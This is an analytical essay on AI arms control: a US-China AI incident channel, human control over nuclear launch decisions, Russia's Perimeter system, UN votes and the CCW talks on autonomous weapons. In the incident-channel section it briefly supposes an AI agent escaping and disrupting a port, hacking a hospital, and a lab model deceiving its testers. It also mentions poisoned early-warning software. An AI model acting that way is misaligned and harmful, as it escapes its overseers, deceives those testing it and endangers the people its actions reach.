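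The disagreement is mostly harmless, but it could cause trouble later. Researchers already use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. A channel for superintelligence incidents in that sense would go unused until such a system existed, while one for AI incidents could be used immediately. An American official wanting to propose a limit on superintelligence alone would now have to use another word.

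The two governments also categorize the talks differently. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the New York meeting was the first AI dialogue held "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also treated it as part of economic and trade consultations. The White House gave the dialogue its own name. The Chinese description is fairly accurate, though, given Bessent's role, since a treasury secretary does not usually negotiate about national security incidents.

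The trade channel is useful for AI talks because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their leaders, and because both governments want the channel to survive for the sake of the companies that depend on it. But using it also means discussing AI alongside tariffs and chip exports. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two sides extend it. If they quarrel over the truce, Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue, as it suspended the maritime talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024.

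A Foreign Ministry statement increases this risk. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, the spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He again described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. If the dialogue depends on respect, Beijing can cite any American act it finds disrespectful as a reason to stop it. The Soviet-American naval talks lasted because both sides kept them separate from the rest of the relationship.

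The Chinese text lists AI as the seventh of eight numbered items. A separate passage after the list provides for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. An accident with a military AI system could therefore fall under either the AI arrangement or the military one, and officials would have to decide quickly which to use.

### What nobody has defined

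Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The older agreements left some of these gaps too, but not all of them:

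| Arrangement | When to use it | Who receives a message | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Left to the leaders | Operators, who pass it to the leader | To deliver promptly, but not to answer |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Incidents that might detonate a weapon and risk war | The other government, mainly by hotline | To notify immediately |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other dangerous encounters | Naval attachés | To report, and to meet every year |
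| AI channel, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Setting a threshold is harder for AI than for ships. Two captains who collide both know that it happened and who was there. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the victim may not know whose model it was, or whether anyone ordered the attack. The country where the model came from has to volunteer the information, and it will weigh what that costs. Let *p* be the chance that the other side notices the incident by itself and takes it for an attack, *E* the harm if it does, and *K* the cost of admitting the truth. A government that cares only about its own interest gives warning when

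*p* × *E* > *K*

Suppose *E* is 100. If an American agent has escaped and is disrupting a Chinese port, *p* might be a half, and Washington should call even if the admission does it 49 units of harm. If an American laboratory discovers that its newest model has been deceiving its testers, the Chinese government will probably never find out. If *p* is then one in 50, Washington will keep quiet unless the admission does it less than 2 units of harm, and it would do more, because it would reveal what the model can do. Governments are therefore likely to use the channel to report accidents that have already crossed a border, and to say very little about the near misses from which each side could learn most. A duty to notify, like the one agreed in 1971, would help only if governments kept it even when the other side was unlikely to find out.

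Governments also have to know about an incident before they can report it, but private companies build most frontier AI, and the September texts do not mention them. The two governments may not mean the same thing by an incident, either. Lonergan notes that China worries that AI threatens the Communist Party's security as well as international security. Beijing might count a chatbot that spread forbidden political material to millions of Chinese users as a serious incident, and an American official alerted to it would not know how to respond.

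On his return from Shenzhen, Bessent said that American companies had to stay ahead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Washington used the channel to complain about such attacks, Chinese officials would soon see it as another place where they are accused. The Soviet and American navies avoided this problem by keeping their yearly reviews private and mostly technical.

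Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Each side could name an office staffed day and night and send a test message every day. That would commit neither government to anything, and it would show whether someone in the other capital answers.

### Russia's absence

Russia was the other party to all the Cold War arrangements in the table, but it is not part of the AI channel. Putin was in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the declaration he signed with Trump and Xi does not mention AI in the text Xinhua published. Washington and Beijing have an obvious reason to proceed without Russia, which has few frontier models that could cause an incident.

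That reasoning considers only where incidents begin. An American or Chinese agent could get into a Russian network as easily as any other, and Russia has about as many nuclear weapons as the United States. If the network were linked to Russia's missile warning system, Russian commanders would urgently need to know whether they were under attack. Washington could tell them over the hotline or through the risk reduction centres. These channels are better established than any between Washington and Beijing, and the United States and Russia could agree to use them for AI without building a new one. China would need its own arrangement with Russia.

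Moscow might also mind the exclusion because it was Washington's partner in similar arrangements during the Cold War and took the partnership as a sign of equal rank. The new channel gives that place to China, and a Russian strategist could see it as evidence that Washington and Beijing intend to set the rules for AI between themselves, as Washington and Moscow once settled the central articles of the NPT.

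### Why a warning channel passed where limits have not

Lonergan does not count the dialogue and the channel as arms control, because they would not slow innovation in either country or change the balance between them, and they come with no verification. They might qualify under Schelling and Halperin's wider definition, because they are meant to make accidental conflict less likely. Lonergan argues that both governments face a trade-off, since AI promises large military advantages but might also upset nuclear stability. A warning channel doesn't make them choose between those advantages and stability. Trump can accept one while believing, as Lonergan quotes him, that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi can do so while American chip controls stay in place. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead even though the Commerce Department had tightened those controls three days earlier.

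A cap on training runs would either shrink the United States' lead or leave China permanently behind, depending on where negotiators set it. Each side would also need inspectors to be sure the other was complying.

Geography also made the AI channel easier for China to accept. China objects to naval rules because American ships come to its coast far more often than Chinese ships go to the American coast. AI incidents don't have this imbalance, since an American model can do damage in China as easily as a Chinese one can in the United States. Neither country is the intruder, so a Chinese official who agrees to exchange warnings is not conceding anyone's right to operate in a particular place. China's interests therefore explain most of why Beijing accepted this arrangement after decades of reluctance about naval rules.

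The way the risk was presented may also have helped. In Geneva in 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and got no second meeting. In 2026, Bessent talked about incidents that could happen to either side, and both governments put the idea in their official texts and promised to build something. No other way of presenting AI risk has gained as much official acceptance on both sides, and "super intelligence" has gained none. But relations were also much warmer in 2026, with three meetings between the leaders by November and a deal on tariffs. Risky interceptions fell in 2023 after the leaders met, without any new rules, so better relations may have mattered more than the presentation.

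A channel that starts without a list of emergencies could still become useful. The hotline started that way, and Washington and Moscow took eight years to agree on a list. They were lucky during those years. In January 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, a few miles from the radar that watched for Soviet missiles. If the bombs had destroyed the radar, American commanders might have thought a Soviet attack had begun.

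## Human control over the use of nuclear weapons

The American and Chinese governments agreed on one sentence about AI and nuclear weapons two years before they agreed on an incident channel. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's collection of such statements, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

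In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised the members of the NPT "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms control official, said that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, according to TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*. That September about 60 governments endorsed a document on military AI in Seoul that repeated the Western wording. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that China did not endorse it. Two months later Xi accepted a much shorter version of the commitment.

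### What the sentence covers

Before a country launches a nuclear weapon in response to an attack, satellites and radars have to pick up something, and officers and computers have to judge whether it is a missile. Advisers then present the leader with options, the leader chooses, and a communications network carries the order to the crews. The Lima sentence covers only the leader's choice, so both governments could let AI interpret the radar data, recommend the targets and route the order without breaking their commitment.

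| Commitment | Warning and advice | Decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not mentioned | Covered | Not mentioned |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Russia's report to NPT members, 2026 | Not specified | Human judgement "decisive" | Not specified |

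The word "control" is also vague. The Pentagon says a person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person authorises it. A person "on the loop" can only stop an attack that the machine has begun. A government could call either arrangement human control, although in a nuclear crisis the second would leave very little time to correct a mistake. The Lima sentence also does not specify how long the leader has to decide or how many people have to agree.

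### The alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where Soviet officers used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The computer reported one missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellites, and that ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

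Petrov could not have launched anything himself. Podvig, the specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that he prevented a war single-handed, because his superiors would probably have waited for the radars before acting. But he did have to judge a machine's warning in a few minutes, and rough numbers show why he was right to be sceptical. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. Suppose also that the satellites never miss an attack but raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000, or about once in three years. When an alarm sounds, then,

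real : false = 1/100,000 : 1/1,000 = 1 : 100

A second kind of sensor changes this. If the radars also give a false alarm on one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong on the same night only once in a million nights:

real : false = 1/100,000 : 1/1,000,000 = 10 : 1

For this reason, the American military looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. But if AI software combined the two, and had learned to treat faint radar echoes as missiles whenever the satellites reported a launch, the radar results would repeat the satellites' mistakes and the odds would go back to 1 to 100. The officer would still see two confirmations on his screen. If he passed on the warning and his leader ordered a launch, a human would have made the decision, as the Lima sentence requires.

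In *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, Mennesson and Harjani (2026) explain why errors of this kind would be hard to find in advance. Developers have few real examples for training or testing such a system, so good results in simulations may not carry over to a crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the software ignored a particular threat, and people might not notice until it mattered. They also worry that an officer under pressure will trust a machine's recommendation because it looks more objective than a colleague's.

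Better software could also have helped Petrov. A program that recognised sunlit clouds would have spared him the alarm, and one that sorted the data faster might give a leader more time to think. So a ban on AI in early warning would not clearly make accidents less likely. It would be more useful to know whether a commander can still see each sensor's original readings after software combines them, but no government has promised that commanders will have this access.

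### Sole authority in Washington

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. He may consult advisers but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and the officers who receive his order check that it really comes from him. About 400 land-based missiles can leave their silos within minutes of the order. A Russian missile would take around half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine much less, so a president who wanted to fire the silo missiles before they were destroyed might have about ten minutes to decide.

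The 2022 pledge therefore described what American governments already did. It has also survived a change of president. In May 2026 Donald Trump's administration told NPT members that it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out. According to the Arms Control Association, Congress had by then made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order.

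American critics of this system mostly worry that it gives one human too much control, a problem the pledge doesn't address. A few people have worried instead that a human may not have enough time to respond to an attack. In 2019 the analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated response system based on AI because they thought faster missiles were leaving the president too little time. American officials rejected the idea, but the proposal shows that not every American strategist insists on keeping a human in charge.

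### Party command in Beijing

China could accept the sentence on human control even more easily. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Its leaders therefore planned to retaliate after an attack, perhaps days later, and had little use for a machine that could decide in seconds. Mao Zedong's rule that the party commands the gun also makes party leaders hostile to anything that could fire without their orders. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control called for weapons to stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", which could include actions by disloyal generals as well as errors by faulty algorithms.

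Chinese officials had also raised the danger themselves, so Xi's concern need not have come from Biden. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, they warned that it could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage "global strategic balance and stability".

But China's posture is changing. The Pentagon says China is building warning satellites and radars and preparing to be able to launch some of its new silo missiles on warning, before an attack lands. If so, Xi or his successor could, like an American president, have only minutes to judge a warning from equipment that has never been tested by a real attack. The Lima sentence would still apply to his decision, but it does not mention the warning, where the dangerous errors would be. Xi has also purged much of his missile force's leadership since 2023. Distrust of his officers might make him warier of automated systems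 because they can act alone, or more attracted to them because they obey.

### Perimeter and Moscow's ambivalence

Russia has a harder time with the idea of human control, because the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate after its leaders were dead. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. According to former Soviet officers, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected explosions and the system had lost contact with the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then fire rockets that would fly across the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

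Perimeter is semi-automatic because it relies on the officers in the bunker. Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, but the leadership rejected it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on command systems, argued that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait when a warning looks doubtful, as can a country with missiles hidden at sea. Soviet leaders had particular reason to want that assurance in the early 1980s, when they believed American Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow within minutes.

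The argument is good, though it depends heavily on the officers underground. They could judge what had happened only from the sensor readings, and unlike Petrov, they would have no superiors to telephone. A human would press the button, but would have very little chance of discovering that the machine was wrong.

Russia still has the Dead Hand system. The commander of its missile forces confirmed this in 2011. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of those forces, said engineers had improved it, but he worried that an American first strike might leave the system too few missiles to launch. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, reminded Trump of Dead Hand during an argument on social media, and Trump announced that he was moving two submarines. Russian doctrine also gives machines an important role in warning. Three days after the Lima meeting, Vladimir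 Putin approved a revised doctrine that lists "reliable" information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones towards Russia among the conditions for nuclear use.

Russia words its statements on military AI carefully to keep its options open. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" and held the human decision-maker responsible for any use of force. It objected to putting "meaningful human control" and several related terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them. At the UN in November 2025, during a debate on military AI in general, a Russian diplomat called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks and said that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). In its 2026 report to NPT members,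 Russia affirmed that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. Perimeter can fit that wording because officers make the last decision, but it might not fit a promise that leaders themselves would always decide.

### The vote on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole command and communications system. It urges the nuclear powers to publish policies confirming that their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use and, as far as national security allows, to tell other countries how they are carrying those policies out.

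None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although several had already promised much of what it asked:

| Country | Vote | Reason | Its own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | Too little about the benefits of AI | The 2022 pledge |
| Russia | Against | The nuclear powers should discuss it first | Human judgement is decisive |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers' reasons | The Lima sentence |
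| Pakistan | Abstained | Ignored risks outside command systems, and differences in national practice | Supports human control over the decision |

Mennesson and Harjani summarise the Russian, Chinese and Pakistani reasons. India also abstained, and said two months later that its nuclear decisions would remain under human control. Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

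The three Western governments gave their reason in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), and repeated the 2022 pledge in the next sentence. Their complaint about how the resolution treats AI's benefits is accurate. The resolution mentions useful applications of AI only for disarmament, such as checking that countries have dismantled their weapons, and doesn't mention that AI could catch a false alarm. The omission seems a weak reason to vote against a principle that all three support, and they could have abstained instead, as governments often do at the UN.

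The nuclear powers probably disliked being told what to do by countries without nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani think they wanted to stop even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. In its separate statement on the nuclear votes, *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States also argued that the obstacle to disarmament was Chinese and Russian behaviour rather than "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States also voted against a companion resolution on military AI because it feared "a global governance regime".

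Russia's reason has more to do with its status as a nuclear power. It wanted the nuclear powers to settle the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up, much as Moscow and Washington had done with the NPT. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers about how to put human control into practice, so they could take a long time to reach an agreement.

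Some supporters had different reservations. Zimbabwe (2025) said its vote was not "a license for any use or threat of use" of nuclear weapons. A country that wants to abolish these weapons has reason to be uneasy about a phrase that could make their use by humans sound acceptable. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026, so the nuclear powers will have to keep explaining their positions.

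### From nuclear weapons to AI in general

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese account of his meeting with Trump, quoted by Lonergan, included the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan hears an echo of the 2024 Lima statement, but the new line covers far more. In Lima, Biden and Xi promised that people would keep making the decision to use nuclear weapons, as they always have. The Chinese government was now talking about a whole technology, and nobody has worked out what controlling it would involve.

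The wider version is as ambiguous as the older Chinese term "controllable", so an American who welcomes it as a promise about machines escaping human control may be agreeing to something else. In November, after the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary spoke only of involving humans in military AI decisions, which is weaker than keeping them in control. The two governments have not published a text that reconciles the versions.

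The broader phrase still has some diplomatic use. Chinese negotiators can hardly call it a foreign idea now, and an American who wants to discuss AI that escapes its developers' control can start from Xi's words. The 2026 sentence covers more than the 2024 sentence, but it is not a bigger commitment, because nobody can say what would break it.

### Low cost, familiar doctrine and actual conduct

Human control over the use of nuclear weapons has gained wider acceptance among governments than most ways of presenting AI risk. American officials asked for a statement on it in May 2024, and China made one in November. Russia, India and Pakistan have since issued their own. Governments may have agreed because the promise required them to change nothing. No country is known to have cancelled a programme or changed its procedures because of it, and in October 2024 the general in charge of American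 nuclear forces was already saying that AI should help with decisions but never make them.

The promise required little of governments, but that can't be the whole explanation. Governments decline many promises that would require nothing of them, and Russia could have made this one in 2022 or 2024. Each government also chose words that matched its own arrangements. American officials wrote about the president's decisions, Chinese officials about unauthorised actions, and Russian officials about the highest leadership. The three systems have little in common except that the person at the top does not want to share the decision with anyone, including a machine. That is a political interest more than a cultural trait, and it explains why the framing fitted existing doctrine so well. Agreement went no further because broader commitments would have required more of the governments. China declined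 the Western wording in Seoul, which extended to warning and communications, though it may also have had other objections to the document. None of the nuclear powers supported the resolution that asked them to publish policies.

The human control framing has backfired only when worded as "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners against autonomous weapons prefer. Russia cites that phrase as a reason to refuse international texts, and associates the related idea of "responsible" military AI with an exclusively Western approach. It accepts human control without the word "meaningful", at least in its own wording.

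A promise of this kind would be very hard to verify. Inspectors at Votkinsk could measure missiles, but outsiders can't see whether a command system waits for a person to decide. The difference may be a few lines of software, which no nuclear power would show to a rival. The commitment therefore depends on leaders continuing to want control. Most will, but a leader who fears that a first strike could kill him before he can respond has a reason to delegate, as Soviet leaders did. Faster missiles and better AI for finding targets would make that fear more reasonable, and a one-sentence promise is unlikely to restrain a leader who has it.

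The Lima sentence could still have a modest effect on conduct. An American or Chinese officer who opposes an automated launch system can now quote his own head of state, and American officers can also quote a law passed by Congress. The two governments could also extend the sentence to cover warning, as the United States has already done in its own pledge. For example, they could promise that a leader would always see the satellite and radar reports separately before any software combined them. Although neither government could check whether the other kept this promise, both would lose nothing by keeping it, and it would address the kind of mistake that Petrov had to catch.

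## Rules for autonomous weapons and responsible military AI

The nuclear powers gave up almost nothing by keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, because none of them wanted a machine to decide whether to use them. Limits on conventional weapons are harder to agree on, because some armies already have drones that can finish an attack without an operator, and commanders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow all want better ones. Since 2023 the United States and its partners have promoted voluntary texts on "responsible" military AI. A larger group of countries wants a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

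### Who signed for responsible AI

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" that required little beyond more discussion. Israel attended but did not sign it. The hosts did not invite Russia, which had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier.

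The United States used the summit to present its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It opened a revised version to other governments that November, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by late 2024, most of them American allies and partners. The endorsing governments agreed to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train operators not to trust machines too much, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not ban any weapon or provide for inspections. Its first version repeated the 2022 Western pledge on nuclear weapons, but the Americans removed it from the revised text, probably to attract more endorsements.

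Much of this was already Pentagon policy, so the American armed forces had to change very little to follow the declaration. In 2020 the Pentagon had adopted five principles requiring its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

| Text | Date | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
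| Political Declaration | November 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended but declined | Not invited |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | Attended but declined | Attended but declined | Absent |

China may have refused to endorse the blueprint in Seoul because of its wording, which was more specific than the call to action's and included the Western pledge on nuclear weapons. But two months later China voted for a UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea had also drafted. The resolution left out the nuclear pledge and went through the General Assembly, where China had wanted the subject handled. At The Hague, China's ambassador, Tan Jian, had urged countries to work through the UN and to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage, according to Gizmodo's *China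 calls for more international cooperation*.

Tan's second point was not new. At a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China's arms control envoy, Li Song, had opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", as South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported. Both men objected to what a strong country might do with the weapons. Neither repeated Zhou Enlai's complaint about treaties written by the strong.

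Russia voted against the Dutch and Korean resolution in 2024, in a forum where it had an equal vote. So its exclusion from the summits can't be the whole reason for its hostility to "responsible" AI, which its diplomats treat as a Western idea. Klare notes that the United States voted for the resolution that year but opposed a similar one in 2025 as a step towards global governance of AI.

By the third summit, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each wants restraint but fears being the only one to show it. The word "responsible" has had some success in China. The country's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 asks countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible about military AI, which places the duty mainly on powerful states. But the framing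 has backfired in Russia, and the United States, which sponsored it, no longer signs the texts that use it.

### Four years of votes

The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. They adopted their last protocol in 2003. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. According to SIPRI, their current group of experts had a three-year mandate, with a substantial report due in 2026.

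In 2023 Austria took the subject to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. The table gives vote counts from the full Assembly for the first three years and from its disarmament committee for 2026. The national positions for 2025 also come from the committee.

| Year | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | Against |
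| 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Against |
| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Against | Not among the opponents | Against |

The names for the first vote come from Human Rights Watch (2024), those for the second from the United Nations, and those for the third from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the American military academy. The 2025 total comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The resolution in the latest vote asked CCW members to move on to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel opposed it, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

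The war in Ukraine gives armies a strong reason to want autonomy. A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can steer itself for the last few hundred metres may still hit. Suppose jamming cuts off 80 of 100 drones, and half of the remaining 20 reach their targets. Suppose also that a quarter of the 80 could find the target alone. Then:

piloted only = 20 × 1/2 = 10 hits

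with automatic final approach = 10 + 80 × 1/4 = 30 hits

Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). None of them had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it. The six do not share Russia's strategic culture or its view of NATO. Ukraine is fighting Russia and the other five expect to, which explains their votes well enough.

Military interest does less to explain why the three large powers differ, since all three are building such weapons. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's larger numbers. The United States still voted for Austria's resolution that year and the next, and changed its vote after a change of president.

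### China's five conditions

China says it would support a ban on autonomous weapons with five features, which it listed in a 2018 paper and used again in a 2022 paper on "unacceptable" weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, allows no human intervention at any point in its task, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It attacks whatever the circumstances or the target, and it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities that its makers did not expect.

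A weapon has to have all five features to fall under the ban. Few real weapons come close:

| Weapon | Lethal | No human intervention | Cannot be stopped | Indiscriminate | Evolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No |
| Drone that hunts radar transmitters | Yes | After launch | Depends on the model | No | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Yes | In automatic mode | No | No | No |
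| AI-guided attack drone with a recall signal | Yes | Possibly | No | Possibly | Not in flight |

The mine comes closest to meeting the ban's definition and falls outside it only because it cannot learn. The attack drone falls outside the ban because it can be recalled, even if it is killing civilians and nobody recalls it. International law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and no general wants a weapon that he can't stop, so the ban would cover almost nothing that an army might otherwise buy.

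Gerald Mako makes the critics' case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), arguing that the definition leaves out many systems China is developing, including some that could fail to tell civilians from soldiers in a crowded place. China would regulate these less autonomous weapons by requiring "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks this would let a person supervise the machine without approving each attack, which would make it hard to say who was responsible for an unlawful one. China has a legal duty to review its new weapons but publishes very little about the reviews.

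A narrow ban can still be a reasonable place to start, if negotiators then work seriously on regulating what it leaves out. China makes that less likely by supporting a binding agreement only "when conditions are ripe", by which it means after governments have agreed on definitions and scope. As long as China keeps its own definition, it can block agreement on definitions while still supporting a treaty. Any government with a large autonomous weapons programme might find this position convenient, so a specifically Chinese view of arms control isn't needed to explain it.

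### Russia's case for existing law

Russian diplomats start from the laws of war, which already require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. These rules apply to any weapon, so a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market is already breaking the law, and no new treaty is needed to make that illegal. The Russians add that governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and that autonomy may make attacks more accurate, so a ban could forbid something useful before anyone understands it.

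This argument is serious, and the American government also emphasises it. Its weakness is that the existing rules depend on someone judging the likely harm when deciding on an attack. If a machine chooses its target hours after launch, in a place its commander has not seen, nobody may have made that judgement. A majority of governments at the latest CCW conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

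Russia's other argument is about procedure. In a 2024 paper, which JURIST summarises, it said that the CCW's experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, and must decide by consensus. It objects to moving the subject to the General Assembly because that would split the work and leave out the consent of the countries that have the weapons. This objection has some merit, since a ban on drones that no drone power joins would protect few people. But consensus is also the only rule that prevents Russia, which regularly loses by about 160 votes, from being outvoted.

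South Korea's East Asia Institute, quoted in ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), attributes American and Russian cooperation against stronger rules to the Trump administration's doubts about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led norms. It adds that both countries have a privileged place in arms control as nuclear powers and permanent members of the Security Council.

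Distrust of the West explains Russia's attitude to the REAIM summits better than its conduct in the CCW, because Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries leading the push for a treaty there. The Associated Press gives a simpler explanation in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, which says that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop the weapons.

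### What the Americans deleted

The Biden administration never wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons either. In 2023 it and six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, proposed articles that mostly applied the existing laws of war to these weapons. It also revised the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It thought voluntary rules were useful and wanted other countries to adopt them.

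In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") (谭, 2026), a Xinhua report based on Washington Post reporting. The same report describes the last day of the CCW experts' talks that month. In a closed session without UN cameras or campaigners, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text, and they changed it faster than smaller delegations could follow. One deleted clause would have required a human to review targets chosen by AI before an attack.

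According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report also dropped the requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It no longer covers the design and development of the weapons or mentions ethical considerations, and it now refers only to the laws of war instead of all international law.

"Reliable" and "traceable" are two of the Pentagon's five principles. American officials presumably still want their weapons to work and want to know why any fail. They would accept these words in a policy that a president can rewrite, or in a voluntary declaration, but not in a text that might later become a treaty. Their public objections in 2025 were about global control over AI, and the deletions in September concerned the substance of the rules. Neither points to beliefs about Soviet cheating, though such beliefs could also explain American caution, because rules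 on autonomy would be as hard to verify as human control over nuclear weapons.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what the experts should do next. The meeting began badly. A dispute over the rights of observers held up the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributed the delay to Russia. The proposal on the table was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and most governments supported it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to it on the last night:

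| Time | What the experts would do |
|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the final text matches the news reports. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The word "negotiate" mattered because a mandate to negotiate would have implied a commitment to reach an agreement, probably a legal one. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it binds them.

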